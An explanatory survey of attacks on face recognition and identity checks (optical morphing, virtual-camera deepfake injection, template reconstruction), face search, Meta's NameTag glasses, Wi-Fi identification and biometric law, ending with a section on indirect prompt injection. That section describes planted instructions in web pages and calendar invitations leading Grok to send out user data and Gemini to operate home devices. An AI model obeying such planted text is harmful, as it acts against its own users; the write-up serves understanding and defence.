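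A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph. It looks for traces of blending, such as doubled edges around the eyes or hair, unusually smooth skin, or odd patterns in the fine detail. A passport office can run this check as soon as an application arrives. However, careful retouching removes some traces, and printing and scanning the photograph can blur others.

A comparison-based detector can examine how the embedding of the passport photograph differs from that of a trusted picture, such as the one that the gate's camera takes of the traveller. Age and lighting shift the embedding of a genuine photograph in ways that the detector was trained to recognise, whereas morphing shifts it towards another person's face. This method suits a border gate better than a passport office, which would have to photograph the applicant itself to get a trusted picture and could then print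 that picture in the passport, leaving no opportunity to submit a morph.

### The Ghost Attack

In October 2026 Fitzsimmons and Czajka described a way to blend two faces with a sheet of glass instead of software. They based it on Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century theatre illusion in which an angled pane lets the audience see the stage and, at the same time, the reflection of something hidden from view. In the attack, the glass stands between the camera and the attacker and reflects a screen showing the target's face. The camera records a mixture:

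I_captured = (1 − R) · I_bonafide + R · I_ghost

Here I_bonafide is the image of the attacker's face, I_ghost is the image of the target's face on the screen, and R is the share of light the glass reflects. Fitzsimmons and Czajka estimate R at about 9% for their ordinary glass. If both faces are equally bright, the mixture is 91% attacker and 9% target. For the two to contribute equally, the target's face must be about ten times brighter (0.91 / 0.09). The tests covered brightness ratios from one to ten. The attacker needs a picture of the target but no knowledge of the matcher, so this is a black-box attack.

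The team filmed a short video for each of 100 identities while the reflection varied in strength, and took 8,482 frames from the videos. It ran the frames through five matchers, at thresholds that accept 5% and 1% of comparisons between different people. Each cell in the table gives the result at 5%, then at 1%.

| Matcher | Frames accepted as the target | Frames accepted as an uninvolved third person | Videos with at least one wrong acceptance |
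| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MagFace | 0.47% / 0.00% | 0.08% / 0.04% | 9% / 2% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% / 5.52% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 27% / 22% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% / 7.26% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 27% / 27% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% / 2.84% | 20.35% / 0.38% | 93% / 19% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% / 0.00% | 25.34% / 13.46% | 99% / 81% |

At the looser threshold, ArcFace accepted 32.75% of frames as somebody else, mostly as a third person who had nothing to do with the attack. This rate makes ArcFace appear the most vulnerable, but at the stricter threshold it accepted no frames as the target. Matching a third person would not help an intruder open the resident's door, but it could do more harm in a police search, where it might point to an innocent person.

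The best evidence for targeted impersonation comes from buffalo_l and AdaFace, because whenever they accepted a face as another person's, that person was the target, but this happened in at most 9.3% of frames. A system that accepts a face as soon as any frame matches would be more exposed, because in 27 of the 100 videos, buffalo_l made this mistake in at least one frame. The paper's highest "evasion success rate", 44.66%, is for MagFace, which accepted only 0.04% of frames as another person at the same threshold, so that rate does not measure successful impersonation.

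Both thresholds, 1% and 5%, are very loose for a lock. Apple gives Face ID's false match rate as one in a million, which is 10,000 times stricter than 1%. Every matcher tested made fewer wrong acceptances at 1% than at 5%, and the team did not test a setting close to a phone's. Unlike a passport morph, the mixture rarely matched both the attacker and the target, doing so in at most 0.39% of frames.

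The results against liveness detection are harder to interpret because the "live" attackers were pictures on a laptop screen. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used pictures to make the experiment reproducible and to avoid research on human subjects, and they expect that living people would lead to the same conclusions. Their table gives a reason to doubt this. With no reflection, the three liveness detectors passed 94.25%, 89.75% and 95% of frames as live, even though those frames showed a plain picture on a screen, one of the basic attacks that liveness detection is meant to catch.

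At full strength, the reflection changed the three rates to 94.5%, 79.5% and 89.25%. Two detectors became more likely to raise an alarm and the third hardly changed. So the experiment mainly shows that these detectors cannot recognise a laptop screen. It does not show how a better detector would classify a living person behind a pane of glass.

The tests on morph detectors are more informative. The team set four detectors to flag 3% of genuine pictures and found that they missed 16%, 20%, 50.5% and 61% of the ghost frames. On the 100 digital morphs, the detector that missed 61% of the ghost frames missed every morph, and the one that missed 16% missed 40%, so neither was reliable even on digital morphs. The other two caught all the digital morphs but missed 20% and 50.5% of the ghost frames, which is reasonable evidence that a detector trained on digital blends can miss an optical one.

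So far the attack has been shown only in a laboratory. Fitzsimmons and Czajka trained two of the three liveness detectors themselves. They also trained all four morph detectors, because they could not obtain the public ones they had requested. They did not test a comparison-based morph detector or a sensor that measures depth with projected light, like the one in the SwitchBot lock.

### A remote identity check, step by step

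Suppose a fraudster wants to open a bank account online in someone else's name. The bank's website first asks for a picture of an identity document, and software checks whether the document looks authentic. RIVR tested such software in its second phase, and Biometric Update reported the outcome under the headline *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. If a forged document can pass, the fraudster may not need a false face. He can put his own photograph next to the victim's name, then take a real selfie of himself that passes both the liveness test and the match.

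A fraudster who has the victim's real document needs the victim's face. The website asks his computer for a camera. Normally the camera's sensor sends its frames to a driver, a small program that operates the hardware, and the operating system passes them to the browser. A virtual camera is a program that appears to the operating system as another camera. Many people use one for ordinary purposes, such as adding a background to video calls. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to misuse it. The fraudster can play prepared pictures or video of the victim, or he can film himself and use deepfake software to swap the victim's face onto his own in real time.

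A bank can require its own phone app instead of a website. A fraudster may then alter the phone's operating system or run the app on an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone. This can let the fraudster replace the frames after the real camera has delivered them, or change the data the app sends to the bank.

The bank's server then runs its liveness test, compares the selfie with the photograph on the document, and approves or refuses the account. The comparison is the strongest of these checks. Ten of the 16 systems in RIVR's first phase met all its minimum requirements for matching selfies to documents, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The comparison is weaker against look-alikes. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median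 system made about 11 times as many false matches between demographically similar people as between randomly chosen ones. A more accurate matcher does not protect against a successful deepfake, because the deepfake presents the victim's own features.

### Why liveness detection cannot tell where a video came from

A liveness detector that analyses video receives only the pixel values in each frame. If a real camera and a virtual camera deliver the same values, the detector must give both the same answer. When a fraudster injects a genuine recording of the victim, perhaps from a video call, the frames show a living person. They contain no trace of paper or a screen because the fraudster never held either up to a camera.

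A request to turn the head will usually defeat a fixed recording, but a real-time face swap follows the fraudster's movements. A detector can still look for faults in the swap, such as a flickering edge along the jaw. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues write that better face-swapping software has made this analysis less effective.

The bank therefore needs evidence about the route the video took. The phone's hardware could add a cryptographic signature to each frame for the server to check. But a signature, like an encrypted camera cable, doesn't protect against a screen held up to the lens, so the bank still needs liveness detection. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks seeks solution to secure live video streams* describes a DHS request for products that defend against injection and are "novel and distinct from existing commercial presentation attack detection solutions".

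### Catching a virtual camera

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for the Kazakh company Verigram, built a detector that tests how the camera responds to new settings, without analysing the picture. During an identity check, their web page requests a different picture size and frame rate. It then records what the browser reports, what the camera delivers and how long the change takes.

To switch to a larger picture, a physical camera has to reconfigure its hardware, whereas a virtual one only changes a software setting. In one pair of sessions, the physical camera took more than 50 times as long to switch. The virtual camera also stopped at 640 by 360 pixels, even when the page requested far more. Behaviour varies so much between browsers and devices that no single sign is reliable, so the team trained a model to combine them. The camera's reported name was not much use, because in 2,078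 of the 2,812 attack sessions it did not reveal which software the attacker had used.

The model was trained on part of a collection that also included 30,000 genuine sessions. It ranked sessions well overall, but a bank needs a fixed cut-off, and the model performed poorly with one. With the cut-off set to miss 10% of virtual cameras, it rejected 14.6% of genuine users. Reducing the misses to 1% raised false rejections to 68.3%, and at 0.1% it rejected 91.7% of genuine users.

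If 100 of 10,000 account applicants used a virtual camera to cheat, the detector's loosest setting would stop 90 of them but also reject about 1,445 of the 9,900 honest applicants. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend the detector only as one layer among several, and they report that a larger training set gave noticeably better results.

The method does not cover attacks that overwrite the video without a virtual camera. An attacker could also try to make a virtual camera respond as slowly as a real one. The team considers this possible but probably not worth the effort. It may become worthwhile if many banks come to depend on these signals.

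Entrust, which sells identity checks, advises customers to prefer capture in a secure app over a website. The advice is plausible because an app can examine the phone more closely than a web page can, but an altered phone may give the app false information.

### How laboratories test for injection

Laboratories have had standard tests for presentation attacks for years, but standard tests for injection are new. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN, 2024), defines the attacks and explains how to plan a test. A diagram of a biometric system in Carta's *Injection attack* (2025) shows the point of entry between the sensor and the software that processes its signal. Carta edited the specification and also runs a laboratory that sells such tests.

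A laboratory following the specification attempts injections and checks that the product still accepts legitimate users. It does not test presentation attacks, which have their own standard, or evaluate cryptographic hardware (CEN, 2024). Buyers should therefore ask for both an injection certificate, as evidence that the product can recognise a virtual camera, and a separate liveness certificate, as evidence that it can recognise a mask.

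ISO, the international standards organisation, is developing a worldwide standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, which is still a working draft and took the European text as its starting point. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that ISO brought together its committees on biometrics and information security because injection involves both fields. For now, the European document is the only formal specification in use, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Experts are also discussing a minimum list of attack methods that every test should include. Without such a list, two products can both pass after facing quite different attacks.

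In the United States, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set technical requirements for remote identity checks. The current revision adds controls against injection and forged media. It also describes checks that even a perfect deepfake would not help pass, because they do not depend on the video. These include whether someone has recently moved the applicant's phone number to a new device, and how long the phone or email account has existed.

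NIST is still working on how to measure the defences, and in April 2026 it was looking for a researcher to improve tests of real-time deepfake detection and injection prevention (Michigan Tech, *PREP0003810 Research Associate*, 2026). DHS extended its rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September (Kimery, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, 2026). The new round also includes sharing deepfake data (Newsroom America, 2026). The RIVR liveness results above come from presentation attacks, so they don't measure how well the same products would handle injected video.

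### Vendors' figures and the record of real fraud

For now, most figures for injection defences come from the companies that sell them rather than independent tests. FaceTec (2025) lists a test in which its software rejected all 48 injection attacks. If the attacks were independent, a product that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 48. Real attackers can also keep changing their method until something works, which a fixed set of attacks cannot reproduce.

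The company ROC says its detector is at least 95% effective, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics and injection detection for deepfake defense a rising priority*. As with face matching, that figure means little without the rate of false rejections. Verigram's detector can catch 99.9% of virtual cameras, but a bank using that setting would reject more than nine in ten honest customers.

Even results from a government test can mislead when a company chooses which ones to publicise. The vendor Aware announced that its active system blocked every attack in RIVR's attack classes A and B and that its passive system blocked every attack in class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet RIVR's limit for missed attacks, so Aware's passive system must have let through too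 many attacks from the other classes.

Claims about how common the attacks are have a similar problem, because companies categorise them differently. One may count every injected video as a deepfake, while another counts only swapped faces. In September 2026, the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a taxonomy of selfie fraud to give the industry shared terms (Singal, 2026, *Beyond 'deepfake'*).

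The ID.me case is better documented, since NIST recounts it in an official publication. It shows that criminals use false faces against real identity checks. However, the figure of more than 80,000 covers only attempts that ID.me noticed, so it excludes any that succeeded undetected. It also does not separate deepfakes that reached the system through a virtual camera from those shown on a screen held up to the lens.

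## Identifying strangers and places from images and radio signals

Anyone who photographs a stranger can search the public web for the same face, usually without the stranger knowing. Liveness detection does not prevent this, because the photo shows a living person.

### From a snapshot to an address

A face search engine such as PimEyes compares embeddings much as a police search does, but its gallery consists of pictures that a program called a crawler collects from public websites. The engine converts each face into an embedding and stores it with the address of the picture's web page. When a user uploads a snapshot, the engine finds the most similar stored embeddings and returns links to the pages they came from.

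Those pages often contain a name, for instance in the caption of a staff photograph or a local news story. In the United States, a name then makes an address easy to find, because companies called data brokers compile public records into directories that list people's homes, phone numbers and relatives. A common name matches many entries, but the page may also mention a town or an employer, which would narrow the search.

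In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, automated these steps in a project called I-XRAY. Ray-Ban Meta glasses streamed video to a computer, which picked out faces and searched for them. The system returned names, phone numbers and home addresses, according to Android Authority's *Meta could soon bring facial recognition to its smart glasses* (2026). MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* reports that the students used PimEyes for the face search and tried the system on strangers on the Boston subway.

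The glasses did none of the recognition, and a phone camera could have supplied the same pictures. But people notice a phone pointed at their face, and searching by hand takes much longer. Meta responded that a small white light on the frame shows when the glasses are recording. Bystanders can't tell from the light that someone is looking up their name.

The students published a video but no error rate, so it is unclear how often the system worked. Errors compound across the steps. If the face search finds the right person 80% of the time, the software extracts the right name 90% of the time, and the directory gives the right address 75% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 54% of the time. Some failures return nothing, but others return a lookalike's address, since false matches are common in large galleries.

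The students did not release their software. People can ask search engines and data brokers to remove their records, but they have to ask each company separately and records can reappear. They can also try to protect themselves by altering photographs before posting them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) built a tool called *Fawkes* that makes small changes to a person's photographs so that a recogniser trained on them learns the wrong features. They reported more than 95% protection. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) then showed, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, that newer models could recognise people despite the changes. The owner of a search engine can also keep a copy of an altered photograph and run a better model on it years later.

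### What Meta planned for its glasses

In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to build face recognition into the glasses themselves. The company called the feature Name Tag internally (later reports write NameTag). According to MacRumors' summary, Meta was considering letting the glasses recognise people the wearer already knew through a Meta service and strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram, but the feature would not let a wearer look up just anyone.

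A gallery of a few hundred acquaintances would mostly remind wearers of what they once knew, whereas a gallery of public Instagram accounts would give them the names of people they have never met. Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of glasses in 2025, so either version could have reached many users quickly.

Meta said it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything. An internal memo had proposed a launch "during a dynamic political environment", when likely critics would be busy with other concerns. On the day of the report, the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to block the feature. In March, three US senators demanded details of the plan in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

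### Three models on millions of phones

On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses to Millions of Phones* reported that much of the face-recognition system was already in Meta AI, the phone app that the glasses need for many functions. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Meta had been adding the components since at least January but had not switched the feature on.

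The app contained three models. One detected faces in the glasses' pictures, the second cropped them, and the third converted each crop into a faceprint, or face embedding. The app would have compared this faceprint with others stored on the phone and notified the wearer of any match. If it found none, it would have saved the cropped face in a folder marked "pending".

Two outside researchers reproduced key parts of this analysis, so the evidence that the code existed is strong. One, Cooper Quintin, works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had already campaigned against NameTag. The other, who uses the pseudonym Buchodi, is independent. The evidence does not show whose faces the finished product would have recognised. Meta could update the stored database, but WIRED could not establish who would be in it or how Meta would create their profiles.

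Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day. WIRED found only a few remnants, including a menu label and a dead link to a recognised person's profile. Andy Stone, the company's vice president of communications, had said that "the feature does not exist", and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had called the report "incredibly misleading". Stone later described the feature as purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Meta denied that the timing of the removal was related to the report, according to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026). But Quintin and Alajaji credited public pressure in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* (2026).

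Stone's first statement is true only in that no customer could use the feature. Three working models on customers' phones are more than an idea, although companies often ship unfinished code for products they later abandon.

In July, Bosworth confirmed that Meta was considering face identification for the glasses. According to Social Media Today, he described a version in which wearers add people they have met, and said that Meta had no plan for a central database of faces. The data would be "encrypted locally to your device".

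Two families from Illinois and California sued Meta in September. Their proposed class action accuses the company of using children's photographs from Facebook and Instagram to develop NameTag and to train image-generating models, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) also reports the claim that Meta extracted biometric information from the photographs. Meta says the suit has no merit.

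### Help for blind people and help for stalkers

Bosworth said that blind users most often ask to know which of their acquaintances are in the room. Meta says the glasses can already read text aloud for them, but a sighted person can also see who has just walked in. Bosworth described a similar request from veterans with brain injuries, who wanted to know who they were talking to and how they knew that person. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have normal sight but struggle to recognise even familiar faces, and could also benefit.

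The senators acknowledged the possible benefit to blind people. A coalition of 75 organisations, including ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), rejected the idea entirely in an April letter to Meta. They argued that stalkers and abusive partners could use such glasses to identify and track people, and that neither design changes nor an opt-out could fix this. The letter cites reports of men already using the glasses to film women covertly, but its examples of stalking with NameTag are predictions, as the feature was never released.

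A gallery limited to people the wearer has met would answer part of this objection. It would help a blind person find a friend at a party without telling a stalker the name of a woman on a train. It would protect less well against someone the victim already knows, such as a former partner who wants to identify her friends or new colleagues.

Even this limited version has to process strangers' faces. To check whether a passer-by is in the gallery, the glasses must compute an embedding of that person's face and compare it with the stored ones. Consent from the people in the gallery doesn't cover everyone else whose face is scanned. A careful design would delete each unmatched embedding immediately, but NameTag's "pending" folder would have kept those faces, perhaps so that the wearer could name them later. Meta did not tell WIRED how long the app would have kept them or whether it would ever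 have sent them to Meta's servers.

### Finding where a photograph was taken

A photograph can reveal where it was taken as well as who is in it. Many phones record their coordinates in the picture file, but deleting the coordinates does not remove the clues in the image itself. A vision-language model can read a shop sign, recognise the style of a road marking or a kerb, and judge the climate from the plants.

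Even if each clue is weak on its own, together they can narrow down where a picture was taken. Suppose it could come from any of 100,000 neighbourhoods. If the language on a sign fits one in ten of them, the road markings fit one in ten of those, and the style of the houses fits one in ten of those, 100 neighbourhoods remain. A model that can also enlarge parts of the picture and search the web may then find the exact street.

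In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 50 photographs of people in settings that could reveal something private, such as a home. The model placed 60% of the photographs within one mile of their true location. With only 50 pictures, the true rate for similar photographs could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. Street layout and front gardens were among the most useful clues. Covering the important details made the model less accurate, so cropping a picture before posting it offers some protection if the owner can guess which details matter. In a later version of the study, with 500 photographs and 11 models, the models consistently did better than people without special training.

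Models locate some types of picture much more accurately than others. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four collections of images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts. People tend to photograph distinctive places, while a random stretch of road may look like thousands of others. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so current models are probably better.

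Investigators also work out where images were taken to find missing people or to check where a war video was filmed. A stalker needs to succeed only once, and can combine several pictures from one account. If each of five photographs independently had a 60% chance of revealing the neighbourhood, the chance that at least one did would be 99%. Photographs from one account are not independent, but posting more still increases the risk.

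### Recognising a person from Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi can identify people without a camera, and the person doesn't need to carry a phone. Radio waves travel from a transmitter to a receiver along several paths at once, some direct and some reflected off walls, furniture and bodies. The receiver measures their combined effect at each frequency f:

H(f) = a₁e^(−2πi·f·τ₁) + a₂e^(−2πi·f·τ₂) + …

Each term describes one path, where a is the strength of the signal and τ its travel time. If the direct signal has strength 1 and the reflection from someone's body has strength 0.3, the total is 1.3 when the two waves arrive in step. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is about 6 centimetres, so if the person moves and the reflected path becomes 3 centimetres longer, the waves arrive half a cycle apart and the total falls to 0.7. A walking person therefore produces a changing pattern that depends on their build and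 how they move. Engineers can train a neural network to convert this pattern into an embedding, as they would with a face.

In *WhoFi*, Avola, Pannone and colleagues (2025) identified the right person from radio signals 95.5% of the time. They used existing recordings of 14 people walking through a test area between two routers. Each person walked in a T-shirt, then in a coat, then in a coat and backpack. Guessing would have been right about 7% of the time, so the signals clearly contain information about identity. However, 14 people are too few to show how well the method would distinguish visitors to a shopping centre.

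Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested 197 people in *BFId* and identified them with almost 100% accuracy. Their method is also easier to use outside a laboratory, because it uses reports that devices routinely send to Wi-Fi routers. Modern routers need these reports, which describe how the signal arrived, to aim it at each device. The reports are unencrypted, so anyone nearby with ordinary Wi-Fi equipment can record them without access to the network.

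Both experiments compared people with earlier recordings made under the same laboratory conditions. Outside the laboratory, an observer would first have to record the target and attach a name to the recording, perhaps using a camera. Moving the furniture or having several people in the room also changes the signal. Choosing among 197 known people is easier than deciding whether a passer-by is any of them, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often a system would mistake a stranger for someone it knows.

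The more plausible near-term use is recognising a returning visitor without knowing their name. For example, a café owner could record how often the same person passes. The evidence so far comes from experiments, not from known cases of surveillance. Todt and his colleagues called for privacy protections in the Wi-Fi standard for sensing. Encrypting the reports would stop outsiders, but not the router's owner, from reading them.

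### Why a stolen face template is a lasting problem

A template is an embedding that a system stores for later comparisons. A template of 512 four-byte numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so a billion of them take up just over two terabytes. Meta said in 2021 that it would delete more than a billion faceprints from Facebook's old photo-tagging system. A thief could carry a database of that size on a single four-terabyte portable drive.

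A bank can replace a stolen password, but the owner of a stolen face template still has the same face, and any system using a similar network will produce a similar embedding from it. The thief can compare the template with those in other stolen databases to find the same person under different names, or with photographs from the web to identify someone whose record had no name.

Theft of biometric data is a realistic danger. In 2019, researchers working with the review site vpnMentor found an unprotected database belonging to BioStar 2, a system that controls access to buildings. They reported that it exposed more than a million fingerprint records and face recognition data. They could not tell whether criminals had already copied it.

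In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) tested the claim, sometimes made by companies, that templates are meaningless numbers that nobody can turn back into a face. They used a face recogniser to convert many photographs into templates, then trained a second network to turn each template back into a picture that the recogniser would match. The attack was black-box, meaning that the team needed to run the recogniser but did not need to know its internal workings.

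At a false match rate of 0.1%, 95.2% of the reconstructed faces matched the photograph from which the template came, and 58.1% matched a different photograph of the same person. The second figure is the better estimate for a case in which a thief steals a template from one company and tries to use it at another. The threshold was about a thousand times looser than the one Apple reports for Face ID, and the team compared digital images without a liveness test, so the result does not mean that 58% of stolen templates would open a phone.

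Image generators have since made the pictures much more realistic. Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) built *Arc2Face*, a model that takes an ArcFace embedding and generates detailed pictures of a person with the same features. They designed it to create consistent images of a person, but it also shows how much of a face an embedding preserves.

A thief can find a real photograph of most people more easily than he can reconstruct one from a template. Reconstruction matters more for people who keep their pictures off the internet, and for databases that link a template to something valuable, such as a bank account or a record of when someone entered a building.

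### How to store a face more safely

Computers normally store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that are hard to reverse. An ordinary hash doesn't work for faces because even a tiny change in the input gives a completely different hash, and two pictures of the same face never produce identical embeddings. Protecting a face template therefore requires a method that preserves similarity.

One method applies a secret transformation to every embedding before storing it. The resident's embedding in the earlier example was (0.80, 0.30). If the transformation is a 90° rotation, the lock stores (−0.30, 0.80). Tonight's embedding, (0.77, 0.34), becomes (−0.34, 0.77) after the same rotation. The cosine similarity is still 0.998, so the door opens. A thief who compares the stolen template with the unrotated embedding of a picture of the resident gets a similarity of only 0.06.

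If the template leaks, the lock can switch to a rotation of 180° and store (−0.80, −0.30). The stolen template has a similarity of zero to the new one, so it no longer matches. The international standard for protecting biometric data, ISO/IEC 24745, requires that templates can be replaced in this way. It also requires that nobody can recover the original face from a template or link a person's templates across databases.

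The protection depends on keeping the rotation secret, because a thief who learns it can undo it and recover the original embedding. Real systems transform hundreds of numbers, but a simple rotation is still weak. With about 512 known pairs of original and protected embeddings, a thief could calculate the rotation used on 512-number embeddings by solving linear equations. More complicated transformations are harder to reverse, but systems that use them often match somewhat less accurately.

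Homomorphic encryption, a stronger approach, lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It supports multiplication and addition, which are mostly what a similarity score needs, so the server can compute the score without access to the face. However, the calculation is slower, and whoever holds the key can still decrypt everything. Encryption also does not stop a black-box attack on a system that reveals its scores.

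Apple avoids a central database by keeping Face ID templates in a protected part of each phone, so a thief has to attack phones one at a time. Local storage is less reassuring when the templates are of other people's faces, because a bystander whose face is stored on a thousand strangers' phones can't find out which ones and so can't ask for deletion.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. It also bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, except to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law has to permit the use, and a court or independent authority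 normally has to approve it in advance. In urgent cases, the police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither ban clearly covers a private person wearing recognition glasses. The real-time ban applies only to law enforcement, and does not cover police searches of recorded footage. The scraping ban applies only to untargeted scraping, which does not include building a gallery of people the wearer has met. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, is more relevant to glasses because it restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. It exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2014 that a home security camera filming a public street did not qualify. A wearer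 who identifies strangers in the street might not qualify either.

Enforcement is difficult when a company is abroad. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI 30.5 million euros in 2024 for building its database from people's photographs without their consent. The US company replied that it had no business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

### Illinois and the courts

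Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private companies and individuals to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. It doesn't apply to state or local government. People affected can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the plaintiffs in the September suit against Meta are seeking these amounts. Meta has paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case about photo tagging and agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle a suit brought by the state of Texas.

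Illinois reduced the potential damages under its biometric privacy law in August 2024. The state's supreme court had ruled the year before that every scan was a separate violation, so a door camera's owner who negligently scanned the same courier 200 times could have owed her 200,000 dollars. Under the amended law, the courier can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method, so the owner would owe her 1,000 dollars.

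Meta's plan to keep the data on the wearer's phone could matter in court. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court dismissed a case against Apple over Face ID because the data stayed on customers' own devices, under their control. But those customers had chosen to scan their own faces, whereas passers-by have not chosen to be scanned, and the wearer can hardly get a written release from everyone on a pavement.

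### British rules and proposals

Britain has no law specifically for police face recognition. Police in England and Wales rely on their general powers, together with data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The ruling did not prohibit the technology. The force's system almost immediately deleted the biometric data of people who did not match, unlike NameTag's "pending" folder.

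In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police use of face recognition and similar technologies. The consultation, which closed in February 2026, proposed clearer rules on when police may use these technologies and a single body to oversee them. It concerned law enforcement, so a law based on it would not by itself settle what private wearers of smart glasses may do.

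General data protection law applies to foreign face search companies, at least in principle. In October 2025 a British tribunal ruled that the country's data regulator had the power to act against Clearview AI, which the regulator had fined about £7.5 million in 2022. The company had argued that it was outside British jurisdiction because its customers were foreign police and security agencies.

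## Assistants that obey text they were only meant to read

Assistants that read their owner's email and calendar can fail in the same way as the door camera that obeys a visitor's written note. When the owner asks for a summary of a message, the assistant may carry out an order written in it.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When someone asks an assistant about the week's appointments, the software around the model puts together one long text. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, and whatever the assistant has looked up, such as the titles of calendar events. In the notation of *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated testing of assistants, this context is

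C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the outside data. The model should follow s and u, and treat d only as information.

The model computes its next token from the whole sequence, whether that token begins a sentence of the answer or a command to a tool. Developers put special markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls the input "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", though all the tokens do pass through the same network. The markers are tokens too, and training makes the model likely to respect them but doesn't guarantee it. An attacker can look for wording that overcomes this training, much as the attacker in the two-pixel example looked for a change that tipped the score.

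Ordinary software can avoid the problem. When a customer types a name into a web form, a well-written program sends it to the database separately from the command, and the database stores it as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is meant to read through the same input. It has to work out what a letter asks for whether it is summarising the letter or obeying it.

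In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the material an assistant is given to read. The model treats that text as an instruction, and the assistant acts against the intent of the system prompt or the user's request. The user is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its safety rules.

### Better comprehension helps attackers too

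A modern assistant can follow a request in almost any phrasing and in many languages, whereas a voice-command system limited to fifty fixed phrases ignores any other wording. An attacker can therefore word the same order to a modern assistant in many ways, and a filter that looks for familiar wordings will miss some of them.

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack that Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, demonstrated on Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company. He put encrypted instructions on a web page so that a filter scanning static text would not recognise them. The attack would have failed on a model unable to decrypt the instructions, but Grok decrypted them while summarising the page, then followed them and sent the user's data to an outside address.

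A capable model may also be better at noticing that an order in a calendar title is out of place, but so far this has not been enough to protect it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack 13 models and compares the results with the models' scores on a hard science exam. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance. The team attributed most of the difference between models to how each company trains them. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), with 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, also showed that capability alone does not make a model resistant.

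### A calendar invitation that opens a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used a calendar invitation to operate devices in a home. They attacked the versions of Google's Gemini assistants then in public use, but only through their own accounts and in their own surroundings. They presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025).

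The attacker needs the victim's email address to send a calendar invitation with instructions for the assistant in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar adds the event without asking. A stricter setting does this only for known senders, which would not stop a colleague or a former partner.

Later the user asks Gemini about the week's events. A central model, called the orchestrator, plans the work and calls on agents, such as one for the calendar and one for Google Home, which controls connected devices. Each agent has its own tools. The calendar agent fetches the events and passes them to the orchestrator with their titles, so the attacker's instructions become part of the conversation.

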